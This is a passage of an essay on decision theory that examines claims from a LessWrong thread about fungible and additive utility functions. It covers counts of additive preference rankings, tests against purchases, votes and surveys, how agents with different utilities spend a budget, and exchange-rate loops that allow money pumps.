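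It fits other cases less well. One exercise in the chapter describes someone who wants four friends to be equally happy. This person prefers happiness levels of $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ to $(2, 2, 2, 8)$, but $(8, 8, 8, 8)$ to $(8, 8, 8, 2)$. If we add equality to the list of things this person cares about, we can't test it by varying equality while keeping everything else the same, because the four levels already determine how equal they are. The chapter also mentions people who enjoy a glass of wine now and then but not every day. Their preferences for wine on different days aren't separable, but according to the chapter they aren't irrational either.

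Fungibility is therefore only partly a matter of description. Once we fix a list of goods, the agent's preferences determine whether its utility is linear or additive in them. Counting the goods differently also doesn't change what the agent will trade. An agent with four paperclips and one staple will swap two paperclips for a staple, but it won't give up its only staple for any number of paperclips, whether or not we call its utility linear in paperclip-staple pairs.

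The LessWrong commenter's claims about fungible utility don't specify what counts as a good. For the same agent, "One unit of X has the same value" can be true when X is a pair and false when X is a paperclip. To test the claims, we should choose the goods before looking at the agent's preferences, for example by listing the things it can buy or make separately.

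## How rare additive utility is, and what the rarity shows

The thread's second claim was that fungible utility functions are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. We can test this by counting, starting with cases small enough to list. Suppose each good is either present or absent, and the agent is never indifferent between two bundles. With only one unit of each good, there is no second unit that could be worth less than the first, so linear and additive rankings are the same and one count covers both.

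### Two goods

We can rank the four bundles of paperclips and staples in $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ ways. If utility is additive, the best bundle contains every good the agent wants and none it would rather be without, so the worst bundle contains only the goods the best one lacks. There are four choices for the best bundle. Each choice fixes the worst bundle and leaves two in the middle, which can come in either order. At most $4 \times 2 = 8$ of the 24 rankings are therefore additive.

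All eight have additive utilities. If both heaps together are best, we give 2 to the heap that ranks higher alone and 1 to the other, so the bundles get 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the agent would rather be without one of the goods, we give that good a negative value. For example, values of 2 for paperclips and −1 for staples put paperclips alone first, then both heaps, then nothing, then staples alone.

So a third of the rankings are additive, which is not a tiny fraction. In the other 16, the best and worst bundles differ in only one good. In eight of these, as in the burger shopper's ranking, one good is separable and the other isn't. In the other eight, neither is. Someone who wants a pair of shoes but would rather have none than just one has a ranking of this kind.

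### Three to seven goods

Three goods form 8 bundles, which can be ranked in 40,320 ways. Suppose the agent wants all three goods and their values are $a < b < c$. Additivity then settles every comparison except whether $c$ is more than $a + b$, so there are two additive rankings. There are 6 ways to order the goods by the size of their values and 8 ways to choose which goods the agent wants, so there are $2 \times 6 \times 8 = 96$ additive rankings in total, or one in 420.

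For larger numbers of goods, we can use counts from probability theory, where the same rankings appear under another name. If we read each bundle as a set of possible events and "better" as "more probable", an additive ranking is one that some assignment of probabilities produces. Fine and Gill (1976), in *The Enumeration of Comparative Probability Relations*, counted such rankings by computer for up to six events, and Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, extended the count to seven. Her counts cover only rankings in which every good is wanted and the goods have a fixed order. To get the table's figures, we multiply hers by $n!$ for the possible orders and by $2^n$ for the choices of which goods are wanted. The entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, confirms both factors.

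| Goods | All strict rankings | Every group separable | Additive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 40,320 | 96 | 96 |
| 4 | $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| 5 | $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ | 2,096,640 | 1,981,440 |
| 6 | $1.3 \times 10^{89}$ | 7.8 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 7 | $3.9 \times 10^{215}$ | 361 trillion | 138 trillion |

With four goods, about one ranking in 3.9 billion is additive. Fine and Gill also showed that the number of additive rankings grows no faster than $3^{n^2}$. For ten goods, $3^{100}$ has 48 digits, while the total number of strict rankings has 2,640 digits.

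Additive rankings are few because each depends on only $n$ values, one per good, so a few comparisons determine the rest. Computations in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011) imply that at most 13 well-chosen comparisons fix an additive ranking of the 64 bundles of six goods. Without additivity, fixing a ranking of these bundles takes 63 comparisons, one for each pair of adjacent bundles in the ranking.

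### Separable but not additive

The last two columns differ once there are five or more goods, because a ranking can then fail to be additive even though every group is separable. The statistician Bruno de Finetti asked in 1951 whether such rankings exist, and Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that they do.

We can build one of Maclagan's examples from an additive ranking. Let five items A to E be worth 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22. The agent then prefers

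- A and D (27) to B and C (26),
- B and D (30) to A and E (29),
- C and E (38) to A, B and D (37).

If we add up the three comparisons and cancel whatever appears on both sides, D remains on the left and A and B on the right. So any additive values that fit these comparisons must make D worth more than A and B together, as 20 is more than 17. Suppose instead that the agent prefers A and B to D, and still prefers them when we add C, E or both to each side. The three comparisons haven't changed, so no additive values fit the new ranking, even though every group of items is still separable.

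The failure is slight. Only 4 of the 496 pairs of bundles have changed places, so the original values still predict the order of the other 492. Some other values never put two bundles in the wrong order, though they produce some ties. For example, the values 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 make D exactly as good as A and B together. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) reports that values allowing ties but no reversals exist for every such ranking of five goods, but not for every one of six.

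The share of these rankings that are additive falls from 95% with five goods to 73% with six and 38% with seven. Maclagan leaves open whether the share approaches zero.

### Several units of each good

Claim 2 was about a fixed value *per unit*, so we should also count rankings when the agent can have several units of a good. Sertel and Slinko, in *Ranking Committees, Income Streams or Multisets*, study bundles that all contain the same number of items. Suppose an agent picks two items from paperclips, staples and pins, and may pick two of the same kind. There are 6 possible bundles and 720 strict rankings of them. If each kind has a fixed value per unit, with a paperclip worth most and a pin least, that order settles every comparison except whether a paperclip and a pin are better than two staples. Each of the 6 ways to order the three kinds therefore allows 2 rankings, so 12 of the 720,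 or one in 60, are fungible.

If the agent picks three items instead of two, there are 10 bundles and 3,628,800 ways to rank them, of which only 24 are fungible. So fungible rankings quickly become rare as the agent picks more items, even with only three kinds of item.

Sertel and Slinko also found that a ranking can look consistent on small bundles but have no consistent extension to larger ones. With four kinds in a fixed order, 12 strict rankings of two-item bundles meet their consistency condition, which is similar to separability. Two of the 12 can't be represented by fixed values per unit, and neither extends to a consistent ranking of three-item bundles. Sertel and Slinko prove that every such non-fungible ranking fails to extend consistently once the bundles are large enough.

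### Rankings with no separable group

Additive utility requires every group of goods to be separable. When there are many goods, each either present or absent, most rankings of their combinations have no separable group except the trivial group of all the goods.

To see why, suppose that every strict ranking of $n$ goods is equally likely. The goods other than paperclips can be present or absent in $2^{n-1}$ combinations. For each combination, the agent is equally likely to want the paperclips or not, and the answers are independent because no bundle appears in two of these comparisons. Paperclips are separable only if all the answers agree, which has a probability of

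$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2^{n-1}}.$$

The chance that a given good is separable is 1/2 with two goods, 1/8 with three, 1/128 with four and 1/32,768 with five. A group of two or more goods is even less likely to be separable, because the whole ranking of its combinations must stay the same whatever the other goods are. Adding the probabilities for all single goods and larger groups shows that the chance that any of them is separable is at most 50% with three goods, 3.2% with four and 0.015% with five. Hodge and TerHaar (2008) proved in *Classifying interdependence in multidimensional binary preferences* that the chance that none is separable approaches 1 as the number of goods grows.

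Bradley, Hodge and Kilgour proved that if two groups of goods are separable, so are the goods they have in common, as Beveridge and Calaway explain. Suppose paperclips and staples form a separable group, and so do staples and string. Then the agent's preference for staples can't depend on string, because the first group is separable, or on paperclips, because the second is, so staples are separable by themselves. This makes complete separability easier to check, because any smaller group is the overlap of groups that leave out just one good. With ten goods, we need to check only the 10 groups that leave out one good, instead of all 1,022.

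### Which rankings should count

A typical ranking from these counts is very odd. Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge (2018), in *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem*, give a ranking of the eight possible results of a vote on three proposals, with no separable group. This voter wants the first proposal to pass if the other two fail, but to fail if the other two pass. The voter wants the second to pass if the third passes and the first fails, but to fail if both pass. Some set of proposals might justify these preferences, but few people would have them about three ordinary goods.

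If more is always better, there are two possible rankings with two goods, and both are additive. With three goods there are 48. To see why, suppose the single goods rank A, B, C from worst to best. If A and B together rank below C, the other two pairs can come in 2 orders. Otherwise all three pairs rank above C and can come in 6 orders. That gives 8 rankings for each of the 6 orders of the single goods. Of the 48 rankings, 12 are additive.

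With three goods, only 1 in 420 of all rankings is additive, but the share is 1 in 4 among rankings in which the agent wants more of everything. With four goods, that second share falls to 336 out of 1,680,384, or about 1 in 5,000. Anyone who calls the additive share a "tiny fraction" therefore has to say how many goods there are and which preferences are eligible.

### Continuous amounts

If amounts vary continuously, there are infinitely many additive functions and infinitely many others, so we can't divide one number by the other. We can instead ask whether additive functions are *nowhere dense* among the continuous functions. The distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values at any bundle. A set of functions is nowhere dense if every neighbourhood, however small, contains a smaller neighbourhood with no member of the set.

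A small change to $p + s$ can make its ranking non-additive. An agent with utility $p + s$ is indifferent between $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, between $(2, 3)$ and $(3, 2)$, and between $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$. Suppose we raise the utility by 0.01 at $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ and lower it by 0.01 at $(1, 3)$, smoothing the change over a small area around each bundle. The agent now prefers $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$ to $(3, 2)$. Double cancellation, the test for additive utility with two goods, then requires $(1, 3)$ to be at least as good as $(3, 1)$, but it is worse. Any function within 0.005 of the altered one gives the same three strict preferences, so the altered function has a neighbourhood, close to $p + s$, in which no function gives an additive ranking.

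*Nomographic functions are nowhere dense* (Buck, 1982) proves a more general result for any number of goods. The result covers every function of the form $h(f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n))$ with $h$ and every $f_i$ continuous, so it includes every continuous rescaling of a continuous additive function. Buck also recalls that any continuous function of $n$ variables is a sum of at most $2n + 1$ functions of this form, so five are enough for any continuous utility over two goods.

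A nowhere dense set needn't have a small probability. Take the numbers from 0 to 1, list all the fractions, and cut out an interval of width 1/4 around the first, 1/8 around the second, 1/16 around the third and so on. The remaining set contains no interval, so it is nowhere dense. But the cuts have a total length of at most 1/2, so a number picked at random has at least an even chance of being in the remaining set.

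To talk about a fraction in the ordinary sense, we need a probability distribution over utility functions, and no distribution treats all continuous functions alike. Suppose agents maximize the expected value of $p + s + c\,ps$, where $c$ measures the interaction between the goods. If we draw $c$ evenly from −1 to 1, the chance that utility is exactly additive is zero, but $c$ is between −0.1 and 0.1 one time in ten. If we instead believe that half of all agents use the two goods for unrelated purposes, $c$ is exactly zero with a probability of 1/2. Claim 2 is true under the first distribution and false under the second, and mathematics doesn't tell us which one describes agents. (The answer also depends on what we count as a good.)

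### From functions to people

The third claim was that if you don't think your utility function is fungible, it probably isn't. A commenter objected that human utility functions may tend towards a certain type, even if that type makes up a tiny part of the space of functions.

Suppose that 30% of people with additive preferences would deny having them, and that 80% of everyone else would also deny having them. By Bayes' theorem, a denial multiplies the odds that someone's preferences are additive by $0.3/0.8 = 3/8$, and an affirmation multiplies them by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$. The conclusion we should draw from either answer therefore depends on how common additive preferences are.

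| Share of people with additive preferences | Among those who deny it | Among those who affirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 420 | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 9% | 47% |
| 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 90% | 77% | 97% |

Claim 3 is false in the last row because most people who deny having additive preferences have them anyway. The first row takes its share from the count for three goods. That share supports the claim's conclusion but makes the condition "if you don't think so" almost irrelevant, because even someone who feels sure of having additive preferences is almost certainly wrong. Hardly anyone would accept that about their own preferences just because of a count.

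Limited memory is also a reason to doubt that people's rankings resemble random draws. Twenty goods make over a million bundles, and specifying an arbitrary ranking of them takes about 19 million bits. By Fine and Gill's bound, an additive ranking takes at most about 634 bits. An agent with limited memory needs preferences that can be described briefly. Additive preferences can be, but so can many others, such as a preference for matched pairs. Limited memory therefore makes additive preferences far more likely than they would be in a random draw, but it doesn't make them more likely than preferences with simple interactions between goods.

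### Evidence from votes

Whether people's preferences are additive is therefore an empirical question. *Building Voters* (Calaway, 2016) describes one attempt to answer it using ballots. In 1990, voters in Los Angeles County decided on three proposals. The first and third passed and the second failed, but only 99,176 voters chose that combination, which made it the fifth most popular of the eight. Voters cast 430,807 ballots for all three proposals and 422,916 against all three. Steven Brams and colleagues analysed the election and argued that many voters probably saw the proposals as related, because all three were environmental and expensive.

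This is weak evidence against additive preferences. Any ballot is consistent with additive preferences, because the voter could assign a positive value to each proposal they support and a negative value to each one they oppose. If environmentalists like all three proposals and their opponents dislike all three, most ballots will be uniform even if nobody's view of one proposal depends on the others.

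Calaway's invented referendum in Dubuque, Iowa, has the same limitation. The town votes on a women's football team, a men's team and a new stadium. Each team loses with 49% of the vote and the stadium wins with 54%, so the town gets a stadium with no team, even though everyone who voted for the stadium also voted for a team. That pattern suggests an interaction, but the ballots would be the same if football fans liked the teams and the stadium independently. To tell the difference, we would have to ask each voter whether they would want the stadium if both teams lost.

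### Purchases

Shopping gives a better test, because the same person faces different prices and incomes. Suppose that utility is additive with diminishing returns, and that each good takes up a small part of the budget. The shopper buys good $i$ up to the amount $q_i$ at which

$$f_i'(q_i) = \lambda p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is its price and $\lambda$ is the utility of one more dollar. Let $e_i$ be the percentage by which the good's marginal utility falls when its amount rises by 1%. If the price rises by 1%, $\lambda$ hardly changes, so the shopper buys about $1/e_i$ per cent less. If income rises enough to lower $\lambda$ by 1%, the shopper buys about $1/e_i$ per cent more. Goods that respond strongly to income must therefore respond strongly to their own price, and in the same proportion.

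The economist Angus Deaton drew attention to this consequence of additive preferences in 1974. In a statistical model that assumes additive utility, income responses therefore largely determine the estimated price responses, whether or not shoppers behave that way.

Competing brands of the same product break the rule. A shopper whose income doubles will buy hardly any more of a particular brand of salt, so with additive utility a higher price should hardly affect how much of it they buy. But if the price of that brand doubles, most shoppers will buy another brand instead. Additive utility is more plausible for broad categories such as food and clothing, which don't replace each other so easily.

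Two purchases can be enough to rule out additive utility with diminishing returns. For example, the earlier shopper bought fewer staples after they became cheaper. No supermodular function with diminishing returns fits those purchases, and every additive function is supermodular.

### Health and time

Utility can't be additive in length and quality of life for anyone who maximizes expected utility and cares about their health. If someone has no years left to live, the quality of those years makes no difference. Additive utility would then require quality to make no difference over twenty years either. Health economists commonly multiply years by a quality weight instead, so that ten years at a weight of 0.5 count as much as five years in full health. If the years and weights are all positive, people's choices between lifespans that are known for certain could then fit an additive function,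 as with the product $ps$, even though their choices between risky treatments don't.

Payments over time let us test linear utility separately from additive utility. Sertel and Slinko describe how to measure a person's impatience by offering a total of 120 dollars in different instalments. Suppose someone is indifferent between 120 dollars next month and a plan that pays 80 now and 40 in two months. If a dollar's value depends only on when it arrives, we can set the value of a dollar now at 1 and of a dollar in two months at 0. A dollar next month is then worth 2/3, because both plans must be worth 80.

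Suppose the same person is offered 40 dollars in each of the three months. On the same scale this is worth only about 67, so fungible utility predicts that they will turn it down. Someone who likes a steady income may well accept. Accepting would refute fungible utility but not additive utility, since the first 40 dollars in a month could be worth more than the next 40.

Habits conflict with additive utility. Someone who drinks coffee every day in January may want it badly in February, while someone who went without may not miss it. We could test for this by asking a person to rank plans for February and March, first assuming they drank coffee every day in January and then assuming they drank none. If their utility is additive, the ranking will stay the same.

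### Good predictions from an additive model

An additive model can predict most choices even when it isn't exactly right. Of the 24 strict rankings of two goods, 8 are additive. For another 8, including the burger shopper's, the best additive ranking agrees on 5 of the 6 pairs of bundles, and for the last 8 it agrees on 4. The average across all 24 is 5 of 6. If we kept adding goods and drew rankings at random, the best additive ranking would eventually do little better than chance. So if an additive model predicts a person's choices among many goods well, that is evidence that their preferences aren't a random draw.

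Small changes are also easier to predict. If an agent has utility $ps$ and 100 of each good, another paperclip adds 100, another staple adds 100, and both together add 201, so the interaction contributes 1 of the 201. If the agent starts with one of each, a paperclip or a staple alone adds 1 but both together add 3, so the interaction contributes a third of the gain.

The LessWrong thread gives the example of surveys in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 20,000. One commenter argued that when there are a billion birds, losing 2,000 hardly affects how much the next 2,000 are worth. Someone who would pay $80 for the first 2,000 should therefore pay about $800 for 20,000, as long as $800 is a small part of their wealth. If this is right, people's utility can be nearly fungible in birds over that range even though their answers suggest otherwise, which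 is a reason to be careful about inferring utility functions from what people say.

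## How an agent with non-fungible preferences chooses and trades

XiXiDu feared that an agent with many values would put all its effort into the one that is easiest to satisfy. We can check this by giving several agents 100 dollars each, with paperclips at 1 dollar and staples at 2, and working out what they buy. We let them buy fractions of an item to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Spending 100 dollars

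An agent with utility $p + s$ gets 1 unit of utility per dollar from paperclips and half a unit from staples. These returns never change, so it buys 100 paperclips and no staples.

With utility $\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{s}$, the return on each good falls as the agent buys more of it. Whenever a dollar would add more in staples than it does in paperclips, the agent gains by moving it, and the same goes in the other direction. At its best bundle, the last dollar must add the same amount in both:

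$$\frac{u_p}{1} = \frac{u_s}{2}$$

Here, that means $1/(2\sqrt{p}) = 1/(4\sqrt{s})$, or $p = 4s$. Four paperclips and a staple cost 6 dollars, so 100 dollars buys 16.7 such sets, or 66.7 paperclips and 16.7 staples.

With utility $ps$, the rule gives $s = p/2$. Two paperclips and a staple cost 4 dollars, so the agent buys 50 paperclips and 25 staples.

With utility $\min(p, s)$, an unpaired item adds nothing, so the agent buys equal amounts. A pair costs 3 dollars, and the agent buys 33.3 of each good.

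All four agents maximize utility, but only the linear one spends everything on one good, so the concentration comes from its linear utility function, not from maximizing alone. Utility with rising returns, such as $p^2 + s^2$, has the same effect. An agent with that function gets 10,000 from 100 paperclips and 2,500 from 50 staples, so it buys only paperclips. If it followed the equal-return rule, it would buy 20 paperclips and 40 staples and get 2,000, the lowest utility possible when it spends the whole budget.

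The thread's example of pleasure, kittens and mathematics works the same way. For the utility $\text{pleasure}^3 \times \text{kittens}^2 \times \text{math}$, the agent does best to split its money among the three in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, whatever the prices. With 600 dollars and the thread's prices, it buys 30 units of pleasure, 200 kittens and 5 units of mathematics, whereas the agent with the weighted sum spends it all on 600 kittens.

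### When one good is very cheap

XiXiDu was thinking of a value that is far easier to satisfy than the others, so suppose paperclips drop to 1 cent while staples still cost 2 dollars.

| Utility | Bundle with paperclips at 1 dollar | Bundle with paperclips at 1 cent | Share of money spent on paperclips at 1 cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p + s$ | (100, 0) | (10,000, 0) | 100% |
| $\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{s}$ | (66.7, 16.7) | (9,950, 0.25) | 99.5% |
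| $ps$ | (50, 25) | (5,000, 25) | 50% |
| $-1/p - 1/s$ | (41.4, 29.3) | (660, 46.7) | 6.6% |
| $\min(p, s)$ | (33.3, 33.3) | (49.8, 49.8) | 0.5% |

XiXiDu's worry nearly comes true for the agent whose utility uses square roots, even though that utility isn't linear. If staples come only in whole units, this agent buys none. The agents in the last two rows instead use what they save on paperclips to buy more staples.

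The additive agents differ in how fast their marginal utility falls. Suppose the price of paperclips halves and an agent keeps spending the same amount on them, so it gets twice as many. With $\sqrt{p}$, marginal utility falls by less than half, so a dollar spent on paperclips adds more utility than before and the agent moves money towards them. With $\ln p$, which gives the same purchases as the product, marginal utility halves and the agent doesn't change its spending. With $-1/p$, marginal utility falls to a quarter and the agent moves money towards staples.

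We can also ask how many paperclips would make up for lost staples. Suppose each agent has 100 of both.

- With $\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{s}$, 300 more paperclips make up for losing every staple.
- With $ps$, nothing makes up for losing every staple, but having 10,000 paperclips makes up for being left with one.
- With $-1/p - 1/s$, no number of paperclips makes up for being left with fewer than 50 staples.
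- With $\min(p, s)$, no number of paperclips makes up for losing even one staple.

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an enormous reward that almost certainly won't arrive. XiXiDu asked why anyone worries about this if maximizers needn't concentrate on a few values. Non-fungible preferences protect an agent from such offers only if they limit how much the promised good can add to its utility. Suppose an agent that maximizes the expected value of $ps$ has 10 staples. A certain 1,000 paperclips would give it a utility of 10,000, but a one-in-a-million chance of 100 billion paperclips has an expected utility of a million, so the agent takes the gamble. An agent with $\min(p, s)$ and 10 staples refuses it, because no number of paperclips can raise its utility above 10.

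### Exchange rates that change with holdings

For the agent with utility $ps$, a paperclip is worth $s/p$ staples at the margin. This is 0.1 staples when the agent has 100 paperclips and 10 staples, and 10 staples when it has 10 paperclips and 100 staples.

A trader can't profit by buying paperclips from this agent when it values them little and selling them back when it values them more. Suppose the agent starts at $(100, 10)$, where its utility is 1,000. It will sell 50 paperclips for 10 staples or more, because $(50, 20)$ also has a utility of 1,000. A paperclip is now worth 0.4 staples to it, four times as much as before. But to get all 50 back, it will give at most 10 staples, because giving more would leave its utility below 1,000. Its exchange rate passes through the same values when it buys the paperclips back as when it sold them, so the trader at best breaks even.

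The agent would lose utility if it treated its goods as fungible. At $(100, 10)$, it might reason that a paperclip is worth 0.1 staples and trade 50 paperclips for 5 staples. At $(50, 15)$, a paperclip is worth 0.3 staples, so by the same reasoning it would trade all 15 staples for 50 paperclips. It would end up with 100 paperclips, no staples, and a utility of 0.

A longer series of trades can't work as a money pump either, because an agent that accepts only trades that raise $ps$ never returns to its starting bundle.

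### Exchange rates without a utility function

So far, we have derived exchange rates from a utility function. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, starts from the rates instead, as economists did before the 1870s. His consumer knows only what each good is worth to it given its current holdings, and it trades until its exchange rates match market prices. We can then ask whether any utility function would produce those rates.

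With two goods, a utility function exists if the exchange rates are positive and change smoothly. Suppose the agent starts from any bundle and repeatedly swaps a tiny amount of one good for the other, each time at its current rate. The bundles it passes through form a curve of equally good bundles. Two such curves can't cross, because the exchange rate at each bundle allows only one direction. We can number each curve by the value of $p$ where it meets the line $p = s$, and these numbers are a utility function. For example, if the rate is $s/p$, then $ps$ is constant along each curve.

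With three goods, the rates at each bundle define a small flat patch of trades that the agent is indifferent to, and the patches may not join up into surfaces. Let $t$ be metres of string, and let $a$ and $b$ be the metres of string that the agent would give up for a paperclip and for a staple. Both can depend on everything the agent has. If a utility function exists, we can draw a surface of equally good bundles with string as the height. The height falls at rate $a$ as we add paperclips and at rate $b$ as we add staples. On a smooth surface, the order in which we take the two derivatives doesn't matter, so

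$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial s} - b\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial b}{\partial p} - a\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial t}.$$

The left side is the change in the value of a paperclip when the agent gets slightly more staples and pays for them in string. The right side is the change in the value of a staple when the agent gets slightly more paperclips and pays for them in string. For the utility function $pst$, both sides equal $-t/(ps)$. Economists call this equation the *integrability condition*, and Giovanni Battista Antonelli referred to it in 1886. With more than three goods, every set of three has to satisfy it.

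Rates that fail are easy to invent. Suppose a paperclip is worth as many metres of string as the agent has staples, so $a = s$, while a staple is always worth 1 metre, so $b = 1$. The left side is then 1 and the right side is 0. Having more staples makes paperclips more valuable to this agent, but the reverse isn't true. A trader can exploit this as follows.

| Trade | Paperclips | Staples | String |
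| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20 | 1 | 40 m |
| Agent sells 10 paperclips at 1.1 m each | 10 | 1 | 51 m |
| Agent buys 2 staples at 0.5 m each | 10 | 3 | 50 m |
| Agent buys 10 paperclips at 2.9 m each | 20 | 3 | 21 m |
| Agent sells 2 staples at 1.5 m each | 20 | 1 | 24 m |

The agent gains from every trade at its rates at the time. A paperclip is worth 1 metre of string to it when it has one staple and 3 metres when it has three. Yet it ends with the same paperclips and staples as before and 16 metres less string. If someone gave it 16 metres, which it would also welcome, it would be back where it started, even though it considered every change an improvement.

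The mathematician Jean Ville proposed in 1946 that a rational consumer's rates should allow no such loop. In *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, Hurwicz and Richter (1979) showed that this requirement is equivalent to the integrability condition. They found it attractive because, unlike an equation between derivatives, it has an obvious meaning for behaviour. Ville also gave a one-page proof that consumers whose purchases meet a requirement of this kind have a utility function. According to *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory*, he did so before the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who reached the result independently, but later writers largely ignored Ville.

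Hosoya shows that rates give a complete and continuous ranking of bundles even when they contain loops. The ranking compares two bundles by following the rates through mixtures of only those two bundles. But when loops exist, the ranking isn't transitive, so no utility function can represent it. In 1950, Paul Samuelson described such a consumer as "easily cheated", because three swaps can leave the consumer with less of everything.

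With three or more goods, the sets of rates that avoid loops are nowhere dense among all the sets of rates Hosoya considers. Claim 1 therefore applies much less widely to agents described by their exchange rates than to agents described by a preference ordering. An ordering is transitive by definition, but exchange rates chosen separately for each bundle will usually produce loops.

An agent can choose badly even if its exchange rates contain no loop. The rates from $p^2 + s^2$ contain no loop, since they come from a utility function, but an agent that trades until its exchange rate matches the price ratio can stop at the worst bundle on its budget, as we saw with 20 paperclips and 40 staples. Its purchases are also inconsistent. When paperclips cost 2 dollars and staples cost 1, it can stop at $(2, 1)$, which costs 5 dollars, although $(1, 2)$ would cost only 4. With the prices reversed,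 it can stop at $(1, 2)$, although $(2, 1)$ would be cheaper.

Hosoya rules this out with a second condition. If moving from bundle $y$ towards bundle $x$ looks like an improvement when the agent is at $x$, it must also look like one when the agent is at $y$. He proves that an agent's stopping points are those of a utility maximizer exactly when its rates meet this condition and contain no loops.

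The same two conditions matter for an agent that doesn't know its own utility function and keeps making small trades that look like improvements. Suppose each set of prices has only one stopping point. If both conditions hold, the agent will reach that point whenever it starts close enough, and also from further away if its holdings stay bounded and don't approach zero. If the rates contain loops, some series of improvements repeats forever.

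### Small changes and market prices

For small changes, almost any smooth utility function looks linear:

$$\text{change in } u \approx u_p\,\Delta p + u_s\,\Delta s$$

The approximation uses the current marginal utilities as fixed weights, like the 100, 50 and 25 in the thread's kitten formula. For the agent with utility $ps$ and 100 of each good, the interaction between the goods hardly mattered when it got one more of both. If it gets 50 more of both, the approximation predicts a gain of 10,000. The actual gain is 12,500, so the approximation misses a fifth of it.

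Markets can make goods interchangeable even for large changes. A commenter in the thread pointed out that people can usually trade one good for another at market value. The agent that wants matched pairs and has 33 of each good has no use for three more paperclips by themselves. But if it can sell them for 3 dollars, it can buy a paperclip and a staple and have another pair. Any gift is then worth what it sells for, so two gifts with the same price are equally good. This holds for every agent that can buy and sell freely at fixed prices, whatever its utility function.

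An observer who sees only trades at the margin will therefore learn little about an agent's preferences. If paperclips cost 1 dollar and staples cost 2, the agents with utility functions $\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{s}$ and $ps$ buy different bundles, but at those bundles both value a paperclip at half a staple. We have to change the prices or the budget to tell the two functions apart.

The commenter noted that the market no longer helps when a sale is large enough to move the price, or when a good is hard to sell, such as time or knowledge. A gap between buying and selling prices has a similar effect. If a shop sells paperclips for 1 dollar but buys them back for 10 cents, the agent with three loose paperclips gets only 30 cents for them, which isn't enough to buy another pair.

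Some preferences don't look fungible even for the smallest changes. If an agent has 33 matched pairs, gaining a paperclip adds nothing, but losing one leaves one fewer pair, so the agent's exchange rate depends on the direction of the trade. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, an essay responding to Lee Fennell's book *Slices and Lumps*, gives another example. Teddy spends his leisure watching half-hour television programmes. He prefers 2 hours of leisure to 1½, but he is indifferent between 1½ hours and any larger amount short of 2.

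At 1½ hours, Teddy would pay nothing for another minute. Multiplying by 30 wrongly suggests that another half-hour is worth nothing. The essay also describes a version of Teddy who finds leisure without television boring, so extra minutes make him worse off until he has enough for another programme. Both versions can have a utility function, and the essay points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require neither smooth preferences nor a preference for more. But neither version has a marginal exchange rate that predicts the value of larger changes.

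### The bird survey

The thread discussed a survey about saving birds from oil. In its best-known version, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 waterbirds, and each group's average answer was about 80 dollars. One participant asked whether insensitivity to scale is rational if utility isn't fungible over large quantities.

As a commenter argued, diminishing returns can't explain these answers if there are a billion birds. If each bird matters less the more birds there are, the 200,000th death matters slightly more than the first, because fewer birds are left. If value grows with the logarithm of the population, preventing 200,000 deaths is worth about 100.01 times as much as preventing 2,000.

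Money has diminishing returns too, so people shouldn't necessarily offer a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds. Suppose someone has 50,000 dollars to spend, and their utility grows with the logarithm of that sum. If 2,000 birds are worth 80 dollars to them, 200,000 birds are worth about 7,400 dollars, which is less than 8,000 but far more than 80.

A utility function can fit these answers. It drops when the population falls from 1,000,000,000 to 999,998,000 and then stays level for the next 198,000 deaths. But someone with this function who learned that 2,000 birds had died last month would pay nothing to save the next 2,000. A real threshold, such as the smallest colony that can survive, could make a function level over some range, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if that threshold lay just below the current population.

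The outcomes might instead include something besides birds. A person who wants to have done their share for wildlife could value that at 80 dollars, however many birds the money saves. After paying for 2,000 birds, they would refuse to pay even a dollar more to save another 198,000. Their preferences can be consistent, but their answer measures how much they value contributing, not how much they value the birds. A fixed budget for good causes has a similar effect. Someone who never gives away more than 100 dollars can't offer much more than 80 for any number of birds, though offering 80 for 2,000 would leave only 20 for every other cause.

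The survey doesn't show that any individual is inconsistent, because each group saw only one number. Someone who has never thought about what 2,000 birds are worth may offer a sum that seems suitable for a good cause. Surveys like this, called *contingent valuation*, ask people about payments they don't have to make. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* reports that critics can always question the results, because of possible biases and evidence that the answers are unreliable. It adds that people do value natural resources they never use, and that ignoring this could greatly understate the losses when those resources are damaged.

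Only unusual forms of non-fungible preferences therefore permit insensitivity to scale, and nothing in the survey suggests that respondents have such preferences. Measurement problems are a more likely explanation.

### The fungibility theorem

One argument on LessWrong seems to imply fixed exchange rates for everyone, including agents with non-fungible preferences. *A fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) restates a result that Stuart Armstrong posted earlier. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the expected amounts of the things you value under a given policy. A policy is *undominated* if no other policy does at least as well on every value and better on at least one.

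Suppose you can mix any two policies by choosing between them at random, so that the mixture's expected values are the corresponding averages. The theorem then states that every undominated policy maximizes

$$c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_n v_n$$

for some weights $c_i$ that aren't negative. (At least one must be positive, since otherwise every policy would count as a maximum.)

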